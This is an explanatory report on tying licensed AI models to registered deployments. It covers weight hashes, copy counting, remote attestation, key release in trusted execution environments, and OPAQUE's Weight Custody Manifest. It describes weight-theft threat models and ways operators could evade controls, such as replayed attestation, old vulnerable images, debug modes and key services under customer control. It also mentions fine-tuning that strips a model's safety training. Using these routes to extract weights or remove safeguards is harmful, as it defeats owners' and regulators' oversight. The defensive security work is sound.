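# Tying licensed AI models to registered deployments: limits on copies and location

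## Why a licence for an AI model is hard to enforce

A licence for an AI model is a contract under which the company that owns the model lets someone else run it, usually with limits on the customer, the site, the number of copies and the duration. Software companies have written terms like these for decades. With AI models, governments now care about the terms too, because they regard the strongest models as a security matter and want to know who runs them and where.

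A licence for an AI model is hard to enforce because a trained model is a file. Anyone with a readable copy can run it in any building, on as many machines as they can get, and the owner may never find out. Engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed ways to tie each authorised copy to a *registered deployment*, a recorded permission that names the model, operator, machines, site and number of copies allowed. The *model owner* licenses the model to the *operator*, which runs it on machines it houses or controls. Cryptography and the security features of modern chips then keep the model from running outside the terms of the record, or at least make that much harder.

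### The file and the chips

The file holds the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. These weights and the code that runs them make up the model. Training is the expensive part. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

Copying a model costs almost nothing by comparison. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the model card in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. The cloud company Lambda puts the file size at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer it in about 21 minutes. The copy is exact, and the original stays where it was.

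Running a trained model is called *inference*. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), takes in the user's prompt, and produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. The chips read the weights again at every step, so the weights have to stay in fast memory. Lambda serves Kimi K3 as a single copy spread over 16 GPUs, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports needing two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. Chips can't be copied like files, so anyone who wants to run a second copy at the same speed needs another 16.

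Hardware limits what a person can do with a model file that is stolen or used beyond its licence, but how much depends on the size of the model. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that no laptop can run the largest downloadable models, but a new line of laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, also called weights. The scarcity of data-centre chips does not stop anyone from running a model of that size. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs only computing power for inference, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

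An *instance* is one copy of the weights loaded on a set of chips and answering requests. A *session* is one conversation or one agent task, and a single instance serves many sessions at once. Sharing an instance reduces the energy used per request, because the chip reads the weights once per step for the whole batch of requests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, found that a small model on one Nvidia H100 used 2.66 joules for a single step of text generation with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256. Requests join and leave the batch between steps. A licence that limits a customer to two instances may therefore still allow hundreds of simultaneous users, and the number of users paid for under a per-user licence gives little indication of how many copies exist.

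The number and location of a model's copies also change during normal operation, so an owner cannot treat every copy as a sign of theft. The *WarmServe* (2025) system adds instances as demand changes and loads weights onto idle GPUs before requests arrive. In the serving setup of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), instances pull new weights directly from the memory of the training machines, relay them to one another, and check each transfer before using it.

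A model's weights are a single large file, which makes them easier to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers, with the know-how behind a model, which leaks through conversations, documents and people's memories. RAND has similarly argued that terabytes are easier to watch than a small secret. But the owner loses this advantage by licensing the model to run elsewhere, because the file then goes to somebody else's servers.

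### Who wants copies tied down

Owners want to limit copies to protect their investment. The weights are the product of their spending on data, computing and research, and an operator who secretly runs five instances on a licence for one is using property it has not paid for. A copy entirely outside the owner's control is worse, because whoever holds it can sell access to it or remove its safeguards.

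Governments worry about which countries gain access to AI capabilities. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop exporting two of its models because it feared foreign military intelligence would use them (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

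Safety regulators have their own reason to want to know who runs a model. A law might require whoever runs a dangerous model to watch for misuse, report accidents and shut the model down on request, but a regulator can't enforce those duties without knowing who that is. RAND warned that someone holding stolen weights could abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring, and a regulator faces the same problem with any copy whose operator is unknown. Registration doesn't make operators competent or honest, but it provides a name and an address, so an inspector can at least find them.

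Customers want the model inside their own country or building, and they accept controls to get it, though most do not want the tie itself. Amazon gave that demand as a reason in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), which announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the offer also includes OpenAI's models. In Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), an executive of the Turkish bank Akbank explained that local rules require Turkish banks to keep systems and data in the country. Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology firm, cited law firms' duties of confidentiality. The oil company Petrobras was less enthusiastic and said it was still weighing the technical and economic case.

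Courts can also order a provider to hand over the records it holds. The Atlantic Council notes that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were stored on its servers. A bank that runs the model on its own premises keeps its own records, although a court can order the bank to hand them over too.

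### Three places that a rule about location can mean

A licence term such as "for use in Germany only" could refer to where the weights are stored, where the computing happens, or where the user is. A company might keep an encrypted file of the weights in Dublin, load it onto chips in Frankfurt and answer a user in Lagos. Chips must hold a model's weights to run it, so there is a copy wherever the computing happens. But a stored copy may go unused for years, and a user needs only a network connection.

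US rules have addressed chips, model weights and remote access separately. Limits on chip exports affect where computing can happen. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended controls to model weights. Users abroad who accessed a model over the internet were long not covered, because the Commerce Department's published opinions did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown describes this history in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, and calls the June order's extension to remote users novel.

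A rule aimed at one place where a model runs can entirely miss the others. Germany's data protection authority found in 2025 that the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek unlawfully sent users' data to China, and asked Apple and Google to remove it. The Atlantic Council observes that this does not affect DeepSeek's downloadable models, which send no data anywhere when a German company runs them on its own server.

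Commercial cloud settings further complicate enforcement because they mostly control where a customer's data goes, which is a different concern from export control. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes options for choosing where inference runs and, separately, where Anthropic stores the customer's data. By default, inference may run in any available region, and keeping it in the United States costs 1.1 times the standard price on recent models. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions for storage but only three for inference, and even in those three OpenAI may route requests, check logins or extract the text of a PDF elsewhere. None of these settings determines where the owner keeps its master copy of the weights or establishes where the user is.

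### Three ways of supplying a model

How well an owner can enforce a licence depends mainly on how it delivers the model. The chip maker NVIDIA compares three options by whose secrets they protect. Serving the model from the owner's cloud protects the owner's weights, running open weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data, and running encrypted weights on those machines protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware for the third option, so the comparison favours its own product, but the trade-off is real.

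| Way of supplying the model | Who can read the weights | What the owner still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cloud | The owner and the cloud companies it trusts | Number of instances, place of computing, every account, monitoring of use |
| Customer's premises, encrypted weights | Nobody at the site, as long as the chip's protections hold | Release and renewal of keys, and through them the machines that may run the model |
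| Open download | Everyone | The text of the licence, and the option of suing |

An owner that runs a model in its own cloud hardly needs a registry of copies, because it can count the instances on its own machines. It can also close an account in seconds and set conditions on use. For example, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes a requirement that business customers of Anthropic's strongest models keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers can now choose to keep them in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software periodically scans them for signs of sophisticated attacks. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot read the underlying text. Even with these controls, the owner cannot control the answers once it has sent them to customers.

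When a model runs on the customer's premises, its owner gives up physical control and has to rely on the protections it installed beforehand. Enforcement is somewhat easier if a third party runs the equipment, as Amazon does at its customers' sites, because the customer then supplies the space and power while the owner has a contract with an operator it already knows.

The developer of an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download, loses technical control over the copies. RAND excluded such models from its security advice because protecting particular copies has no value after publication. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, whose obligations may bind a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but they cannot stop a server from loading the weights. Open-weight models also put pressure on the owners of closed models, since some customers will switch to an open-weight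 model if they can't run a closed one locally. Infobae's report, following TechCrunch, cites this commercial pressure as a reason for the move onto customers' premises.

### The parts of a scheme

Most of the technology needed to enforce a licence on the customer's premises already exists. The owner sends the weights in encrypted form, and the operator's computer decrypts them only inside a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated part of the machine that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The chip first supplies signed evidence of what it is and what software it has loaded. Checking this evidence from afar is called *remote attestation*. A service called a *key broker* compares the evidence with the owner's policy and releases the decryption key only if the two match.

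A released key would otherwise work indefinitely, so the owner can attach a *lease*, a permission to run that expires unless the owner renews it. Attestation alone identifies a chip but does not show where it is. *Location verification* provides evidence that the chip is within a certain distance of a known place. A *hardware lock* changes the weights themselves so that they are useless or slow on any chip but the intended one.

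A *fingerprint* is a hidden trait of a model that lets its owner recognise a copy if these measures fail, for example by asking a suspicious service questions chosen to reveal the trait. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Locks on the weights do not prevent it, because it uses the stronger model's answers rather than its weights.

A working licensing scheme has to do four things. It must identify which model is running, on which machines and under whose responsibility. It must count all running copies, including any the operator does not disclose. It must locate the chips precisely enough to tell whether they are in the permitted building or country. And it must stop copies from running when the licence ends, even if the operator does not agree.

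## What is registered and what is counted

A registry entry can tie a copy of a model to its licence only if somebody can compare the entry with a real machine. Suppose a model owner lets a bank in Frankfurt run two instances of a large model for a year, with 16 chips for each. A useful entry would give the model's name, its version and a *cryptographic hash* of its weights, which is a short number computed from the weights file that identifies its exact contents. It would name the bank as the operator, list the 32 chips by their manufacturer-assigned identities, and give the building's address. It would also state the limit of two instances and the date the permission ends.

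The hash lets an inspector detect that the bank has swapped in a different model, and the chip list lets them spot hardware that doesn't belong. The chip list also roughly caps the number of copies, since 32 chips hold only two copies of a model this size. That cap fails if the bank shrinks the model, so the entry also needs to state the number of copies allowed. An entry is only the operator's claim until somebody checks it, and remote attestation is the way to do that without a visit.

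The closest published format is the signed deployment record in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards). The record holds the model's name, the hash of its weights, evidence from the hardware and the time of deployment. It also holds a public key that customers can use to verify that an answer came from that deployment. It has no field for the number of copies, the site or an expiry date. The draft lapsed in October 2026, as Internet-Drafts do after six months unless renewed.

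### What a hash identifies

SHA-256, the hash function in Sharif's draft, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. It always gives the same number for the same file, but a completely different one if a single bit changes. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A registry can therefore store 64 characters instead of a file as large as Kimi K3's, so it never needs to hold the secret weights.

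Computing one hash over a file that large is slow, so Sharif's draft has an alternative for big models. The owner hashes each layer separately, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. If that final hash is wrong, an inspector can compare the layer hashes to find which layer changed. The draft also requires a fixed order for the weights, because the same weights saved in a different order would give a different hash.

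A hash identifies a model but cannot be used to count copies, because every copy of the same file has the same hash.

Hash matching is also easy to evade. Someone who has stolen a model can change one weight by an amount no user would notice, and the file's hash will no longer match any on record. So although a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical, a mismatch is weak evidence that two models are different. Hashes work well for enforcing a rule that only listed files may receive a decryption key, because a thief gains nothing by failing to match. They work poorly for finding stolen copies, so owners need fingerprints for that.

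### Models made from other models

Honest operators change weights too. *Fine-tuning* trains a model a little further on new data, such as the bank's own correspondence, and shifts many of the weights. *Quantisation*, a common way of compressing a model, stores each weight in fewer bits. Either one produces a new file with a new hash. A registry that accepts only the original hash will reject the bank's legitimate version, but one that accepts any file the bank labels as a version of the model makes the check useless.

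For quantisation, Sharif proposes a linking record. Whoever compresses the model signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and compressed files, the tool used and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer may mean somebody tampered with it. Sharif cites research in which attackers planted malicious weights in compressed models and got them past standard security checks 88.7% of the time. The draft has no equivalent record for fine-tuning, and error limits would not help there, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights.

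*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most powerful models, with derived models grouped into families. It notes that GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and had grown to at least fifty by the time of writing. A developer would file a full entry only for the most capable members of a family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20% in size, training compute or training data. For a lesser version, the developer would report only the name.

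That suits an official who wants to know how powerful a company's models are, but not a key broker, which has to accept or reject one particular file. It also misses some of the changes a safety regulator would care about most. McKernon and colleagues describe BadLlama, in which researchers easily removed the safety training from Meta's downloadable Llama 2 with a little more fine-tuning. A change like that adds no parameters and very little compute, so it would stay far below the 20% line. They would also require a new entry when a version scores much higher on tests of dangerous abilities, but they concede that reliable tests did not exist in 2024.

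*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require developers to hold an *application licence* to build on a licensed model, so that the regulator could check their modifications. Approval would be automatic if the application brought no significant increase in capability. ControlAI doesn't explain who would judge that, and developers who judge their own changes have a reason to call them minor.

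A licence for the Frankfurt bank could combine these ideas. Each derived file would get its own hash and a link to the parent entry, and the owner would approve the file before the bank received a key for it. The limit of two instances would have to cover the parent model and all its derived files together, because otherwise the bank could fine-tune five versions and run two of each.

### What the proposals would record

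The proposals disagree about what a register should list. McKernon and colleagues would list models, and a developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training or 10¹² parameters active while it runs. The entry would include the developer's legal name and address, the model's size, training compute, general architecture, security measures and test results, and whether the weights are public. Businesses would have to verify that any qualifying model they use is registered or face fines, but operators would not have to file anything about their own machines.

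McKernon and colleagues considered recording the location of hardware but decided against it. They argue that saboteurs and hackers could use such a list, and that governments do not always keep lists safe. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They would have developers report total computing capacity, whether the model runs on their own premises or in the cloud, and which cloud companies they use. They also recommend, less strongly, reporting how many AI chips a developer uses and of which types.

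A serious objection to an entry like the Frankfurt one is that a central database with the chips and address of every licensed deployment would give anyone who wants to steal weights a list of targets. The obvious remedy is to split the record, so that the public part shows only that a valid entry exists and the details stay with the owner, the operator and perhaps a regulator.

Other researchers want to register *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods or writing software. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains that existing records aren't enough to single out the agent a complaint is about, because documentation describes a whole system and user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each *agent instance* a unique identifier, possibly linked to safety certificates and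 to a person or company responsible for it. The identifier could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so that an investigator could trace them back to it.

Chan and colleagues use "instance" to mean a model set up for one particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. This is much closer to a session than to a copy of the weights, and they note that one piece of hardware may process several agent instances together in a batch. A million agent identifiers could therefore belong to a few thousand copies of a model, or to a few hundred. Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a registry of these identifiers.

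*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme based on liability, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would link every registered agent to an identified *legal person*, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued. The public could search the register by agent but not by name, and the registrar would hold the identity of the person responsible. Detailed records would stay in a private system, which is roughly the split described above.

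Blycha and colleagues' rules on replication come closer than any of the other proposals to limiting copies. When an agent copies itself or creates a helper, the new agent must get a *child entry* under its creator's entry. The responsible person decides in advance how many such agents there may be, which models and machines they may run on, and how long their credentials last. These limits apply to agents rather than copies of the weights, and a new agent may be just another session on a copy that was already running. Software that checks each agent's actions would enforce the limits, and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that none of this stops somebody from running an open-weight model on outside hardware, and they list testing of the scheme among their open questions.

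ControlAI proposes licensing the stages of production. Besides the application licence, there would be a *training licence* for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and a *compute licence* for data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Holders of a compute licence would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. An Nvidia H200 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the threshold is about a hundred chips. A company could run six copies of Kimi K3 on 96 of them without a compute licence. The threshold makes sense for catching large training runs, but it would miss a lot of inference.

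### What registration laws require now

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires registration of systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe the register as mainly a contact directory. Developers of general-purpose models must separately document the architecture and number of parameters, which are the same for every copy of a model.

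China has the larger working system. Companies must file generative AI services with the regulator before offering them to the public, and a product that uses an already filed model goes through a lighter registration. By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. A year earlier, 611 services had been filed, according to *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025) from the state news site 人民網. Products must display the name of the model they use and its filing number, so a customer can trace an app to a filing.

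These totals are not the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and they are an even poorer guide to the number of copies. Three of the services added in September and October offer generative functions directly on mobile devices, so one filing might cover as many copies as there are phones with the feature. Apple's entries are divided by device type. Apple Intelligence was approved for iPhones in July 2026 and registered for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

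Qian analysed more than 6,000 Chinese filings in *China's AI Landscape* and found that they also track families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, and most later updates never appear. A company that uses a model only internally, such as a Chinese bank running one for its own staff, does not have to file.

Sources disagree about how to treat companies that install a model on their own servers. Sabio, in the consultancy guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, says every independently deployed model must go through the full filing procedure. Qian groups unmodified models installed locally with services that access someone else's model over the internet. If Sabio is right, this requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to registering a copy, although one filing could still cover any number of servers.

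None of these accounts of the European and Chinese systems mentions a field for the number of running copies or the address of the machines. The accounts only summarise the laws, so some local offices may ask for more. But a register that holds only contact details or one entry per model family could not be used to count copies. The United States has even less in place. Blycha and colleagues note that Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to the strongest models before release, and that its provisions on those models do not authorise mandatory licensing.

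Registration still gives inspectors somewhere to start. Chinese police inspected registered models and services across the country in 2026 and found problems with training data at more than 60% of the firms, Global Times reports. They also found that some companies' practices differed greatly from their written policies. A regulator should expect similar differences between the number of copies a company reports and the number it runs.

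Singapore's government is building an internal register that tracks the ownership and activity of AI agents used by about 150,000 public officers, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). It is also considering whether a national register is needed, and is working with GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Google and Infoblox on using internet domain names to identify agents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that the companies demonstrated this kind of identification in October. GoDaddy already runs a commercial register that ties an agent to a domain name. A domain name is a good way to find out who is responsible for an agent, but it can't show how many copies are running, because any number of machines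 can answer at one address.

### Why two copies can mean almost any amount of use

Even if a registry recorded the number of instances and the Frankfurt bank kept to its two, the owner would know very little about how much the bank uses the model. If each instance handled 256 requests at once, as the chip in Luo and colleagues' test did, the two would be writing 512 answers at any moment. Customers spend most of a conversation reading and typing. If each one waits for an answer a tenth of the time, the two instances could keep about 5,000 conversations open.

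The difference in output is just as large. At 20 tokens per second for each answer, 512 simultaneous answers produce about 885 million tokens a day. With only one answer at a time on each instance, the total would be about 3.5 million. The licence fee and the registry entry would be the same in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, because a model spread over 16 chips will have a different best batch size and each answer slows down as the batch grows. Operators still have an incentive to fill the batch, because doing so saves energy.

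A licence could count other things, and each has its own loopholes.

| Unit | What it measures | How an operator can get round a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | How many sets of weights are loaded and could answer | Put more requests through each copy, or move the copies to faster chips |
| Chips | The hardware available, and so roughly the most work possible | Replace old chips with newer ones, or compress the model so that more copies fit |
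| Tokens | The work actually done | Under-report, if the operator's own software does the counting |
| Sessions | How many conversations or tasks are open | Run many people's work through one session, or never close it |

A contract that limits copies has to define what counts as one. Systems like WarmServe load copies in advance, and these can sit in memory for hours without handling a request. Some serving systems use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, with the weights loaded on both. If the contract doesn't specify whether an idle copy counts, or whether the paired groups count as one copy or two, an honest operator could exceed the limit by accident.

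The best unit to count depends on who needs the count. An owner that wants to be paid for use should count tokens. A regulator that worries about theft or wants to be able to shut a model down needs to know about copies, because the weights could leak from any copy, however little work it does. Chips are the easiest to verify, since an inspector can see them. Sessions are the weakest basis for a limit now that one agent task can run for days and start other agents.

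Tokens are hard to count honestly on somebody else's machine. Sharif's draft helps by giving each signed answer a sequence number, so an auditor who collects the answers can spot missing ones. The count is reliable only if the software that assigns the numbers runs where the operator can't alter it.

An auditor can also use one unit to check another. If the auditor knows which 32 chips the bank has registered, they can work out the most tokens those chips could produce in a month. If the bank's customers received more than that, some of the tokens came from unregistered hardware. This test would miss an extra copy run for light use, because the total would stay below that maximum.

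## Giving the decryption key only to approved machines

A model's owner can rely on software running in someone else's building only if the people there cannot alter or inspect it while it runs, and the weights need the same protection. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip has to multiply the actual numbers, so the weights must be readable somewhere in memory. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for AI models.

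The practical alternative is to decrypt the model weights only inside a trusted execution environment that has passed attestation, an approach the industry calls *confidential computing*. In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for companies that want to put a proprietary model on a customer's machines. The Frankfurt bank, with its two instances and 32 chips, is again the example customer.

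Servers usually run *virtual machines*, software computers that share one physical machine, the *host*. The host's administrator can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts that memory, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. Some Intel and AMD server processors can do this, and recent NVIDIA GPUs also have a confidential mode.

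### What the owner prepares

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the owner first encrypts the model files. It also builds and signs a *software image*, a package of everything that will run in the confidential virtual machine, including the program that loads the model. Then it writes a policy stating which image, firmware and hardware settings it accepts. The owner stores the policy and the key in a *key management service*, which includes the key broker and releases keys according to set rules.

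Encrypting the model files prevents the simplest kind of theft, because a bank employee who copies them from a disk or a backup can't read them without the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* therefore requires that model files stay encrypted whenever they are outside the virtual machine, and that keys stay out of any storage the host can access.

The thief can still keep the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for somebody to break the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk and advise against using one key for too many copies. If each customer's file has its own key, a leaked key is useful only to somebody who also has that customer's file.

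The image doesn't need to be secret. It should fetch the weights, decrypt them, run the model and do nothing else with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that works for many models, because anyone who gets the image can take it apart and would soon find a key hidden inside it.

Deciding who builds the image is harder. If the owner builds it, the bank can't be sure it doesn't send customers' data somewhere. If the bank builds it, the owner can't be sure it doesn't save the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's best answer is a *reproducible build*, in which both sides can read the source code, each compiles it separately, and they check that the results are identical. NVIDIA has the owner build the image and expects the two sides to agree on signed packages without reading each other's code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds that source review or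 reproducible builds may still be necessary where the software handles customers' data, as it would at a bank.

### Starting the machine and collecting evidence

The bank now sets up the host, assigns GPUs, switches on their confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the owner's image. It controls every part of this, so it could instead start an altered image with an extra program that writes the weights to disk. But during startup the machine takes *measurements*, which are hashes of the software it loads. Any change to the image changes these hashes, so the altered image can run but never receives a key.

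The bank might record the evidence from an untampered machine's startup and resend it for a tampered one. To prevent this, the *verifier*, the program that checks the evidence, sends a *nonce*, a random number it uses only once. Software in the virtual machine then gathers signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements, all bound to that nonce. Recorded evidence contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

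A program that imitates a GPU also fails, because it can't produce a valid signature. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture, and the key is never exposed to the host or the chip's firmware.

The verifier compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements and settings that the policy allows. NVIDIA lists what makes it reject a machine:

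- evidence that is out of date
- firmware or an image that doesn't match the reference values
- security features that somebody has switched off
- revoked certificates, or a GPU in a state the policy doesn't allow

The check for disabled features matters because protected environments often have a debug mode that lets engineers watch a program as it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in debug mode, they can probably be decrypted outside the protected environment.

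Old software can also expose the weights. Suppose the owner finds a security hole in last year's image and releases a fixed version. The old image still has a valid signature, and its measurements still match last year's reference values. Unless the owner removes those values from the policy, the bank can start the old image, receive a key and use the hole to get the weights. The owner therefore has to keep the policy up to date for as long as the licence lasts, and an owner with dozens of customers has to do this for all of them at once.

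### Releasing the key

Once the evidence passes, the key broker confirms who is asking and sends the key over a protected channel. In a design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected environment creates a new pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed evidence. The broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the environment holding the matching private key can decrypt it. The bank's network carries every message, but the bank can't recover the model's key by recording them. An unapproved machine that submitted an approved machine's evidence couldn't decrypt the reply either.

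Many systems also use *envelope encryption*, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, kept in the key service, encrypts the first. The owner can then change the second key without re-encrypting terabytes of weights.

The software in the virtual machine now decrypts the model files in protected memory and begins answering requests. The weights must then move from the processor to the GPUs. If the GPUs have a confidential mode, the processor encrypts the weights again for the transfer. Some AI chips lack this mode, so designers attach them to the processor's protected environment instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that approach is not completely secure, because the data crosses between the two chips unencrypted.

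The largest models are harder to protect because they run on more than one server. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs 16, so the weights and calculations also have to be protected as they pass between servers. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the connections between AI chips. An owner licensing a model of that size should ask about these connections first.

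All of this has to *fail closed*, meaning that any mismatch results in no key. This protects the owner, but if the bank installs a firmware update before the owner has approved it, the model won't start the next time the machine reboots. Each side therefore needs notice of the other's changes. NVIDIA also requires a log of every check and key release, without any prompts, answers, weights or keys in it.

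The basic procedure does not limit the number of copies. An approved image on suitable hardware passes each time, so a bank that starts it five times could receive five keys. NVIDIA's grounds for rejection mostly concern the type and condition of the hardware. The owner would have to add each chip's identity to the policy to limit the bank to its 32 registered chips, and the broker would have to track earlier key releases to limit it to two instances. NVIDIA also says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a running copy keeps running unless the owner adds a lease.

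### Who controls the key service

The security of the arrangement depends on who can change the policy, because anyone who can edit the list of approved images can approve their own. NVIDIA gives control of the policy to a *key-release authority*, which also manages the reference values and the key store, and by default has no administrative access to the host. The operator administers the host and never sees the keys. NVIDIA doesn't specify which company should be the authority, and for the owner that is the most important choice in the design.

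Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service and warn against a fourth option, letting someone other than the owner control it.

| Where the key service runs | Who could misuse it | What it means for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account at the cloud company hosting the model | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over an administrator's account | Easiest to set up, because the cloud may already support checks on protected environments |
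| The owner's own machine | Anyone who breaks into that machine or its connection | The owner must build the service and the evidence checks correctly |
| Inside the protected environment | Anyone who defeats the environment itself | Hard to build, since some environments have no permanent storage |
| A machine the customer controls | The customer | The protection against the customer is a software setting |

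In NVIDIA's flow, the owner loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. This lets the model start when the outside connection is down, and it works for customers that allow no outside connection. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that placing the service under anyone else's control, with only software policies to protect it, breaks the guarantee to the owner, because whoever runs the service could decrypt the weights if they got the encrypted files. The Frankfurt bank already has those files, so running the key service too would give it everything it needed to decrypt the weights.

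The two positions are compatible if the machine sits in the bank's building while the owner administers it. NVIDIA's design allows for a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The bank could house one that only the owner can configure. This protects against the bank's ordinary administrators, but the owner has to maintain a device it can't visit at will, and the device becomes a target for attackers.

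RAND's security levels for model weights are stricter. For the top two levels, meant to withstand attacks by states, RAND wants the key to the weights generated and stored inside the protected environment, which effectively leaves only the third option in the table. RAND's advice and the Pattern Labs paper aren't entirely independent, because Pattern Labs (now Irregular) notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

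Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each decryption. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when a model has to load. That could work for a bank that restarts its instances once a month, but it would be a poor fit for a deployment that adds and removes copies all day.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for setting the conditions under which a model's weights may be decrypted. The model's owner signs the conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machines prove that they meet them. Without the standard, an owner that licenses the same model to customers on different clouds and processors would have to write its conditions differently for each. Help Net Security's *A new open standard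 locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite.

The exchange closely resembles NVIDIA's. The protected program asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor then produces evidence that ties the challenge to the running software and to a key for receiving the reply. The GPU does the same where the conditions require it. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it seals the decryption key to that launch. Owners can withdraw access if the conditions change.

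OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that existing confidential AI protects customers from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer." That overstates the novelty a little, since keeping weights from the customer is also a goal of NVIDIA's architecture and the Pattern Labs paper. The standard adds a common way of writing down the conditions. For the Frankfurt licence, the manifest could be the part of the registry entry that a machine enforces.

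OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of reproducibility that Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for.

A company that downloads the kit sees much less than this, because the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing them shows that the reference code makes the right decisions when it gets the evidence it expects. Finding out whether a particular server produces genuine evidence takes a separate test on that server.

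### Models on machines that AWS runs

The on-premises Claude offer that Amazon announced on 2 December 2026 works differently. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, sells it as part of AWS AI Factories, a service that has existed since December 2025 and also lists OpenAI's models. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude Fable is available only in a limited number of regions.

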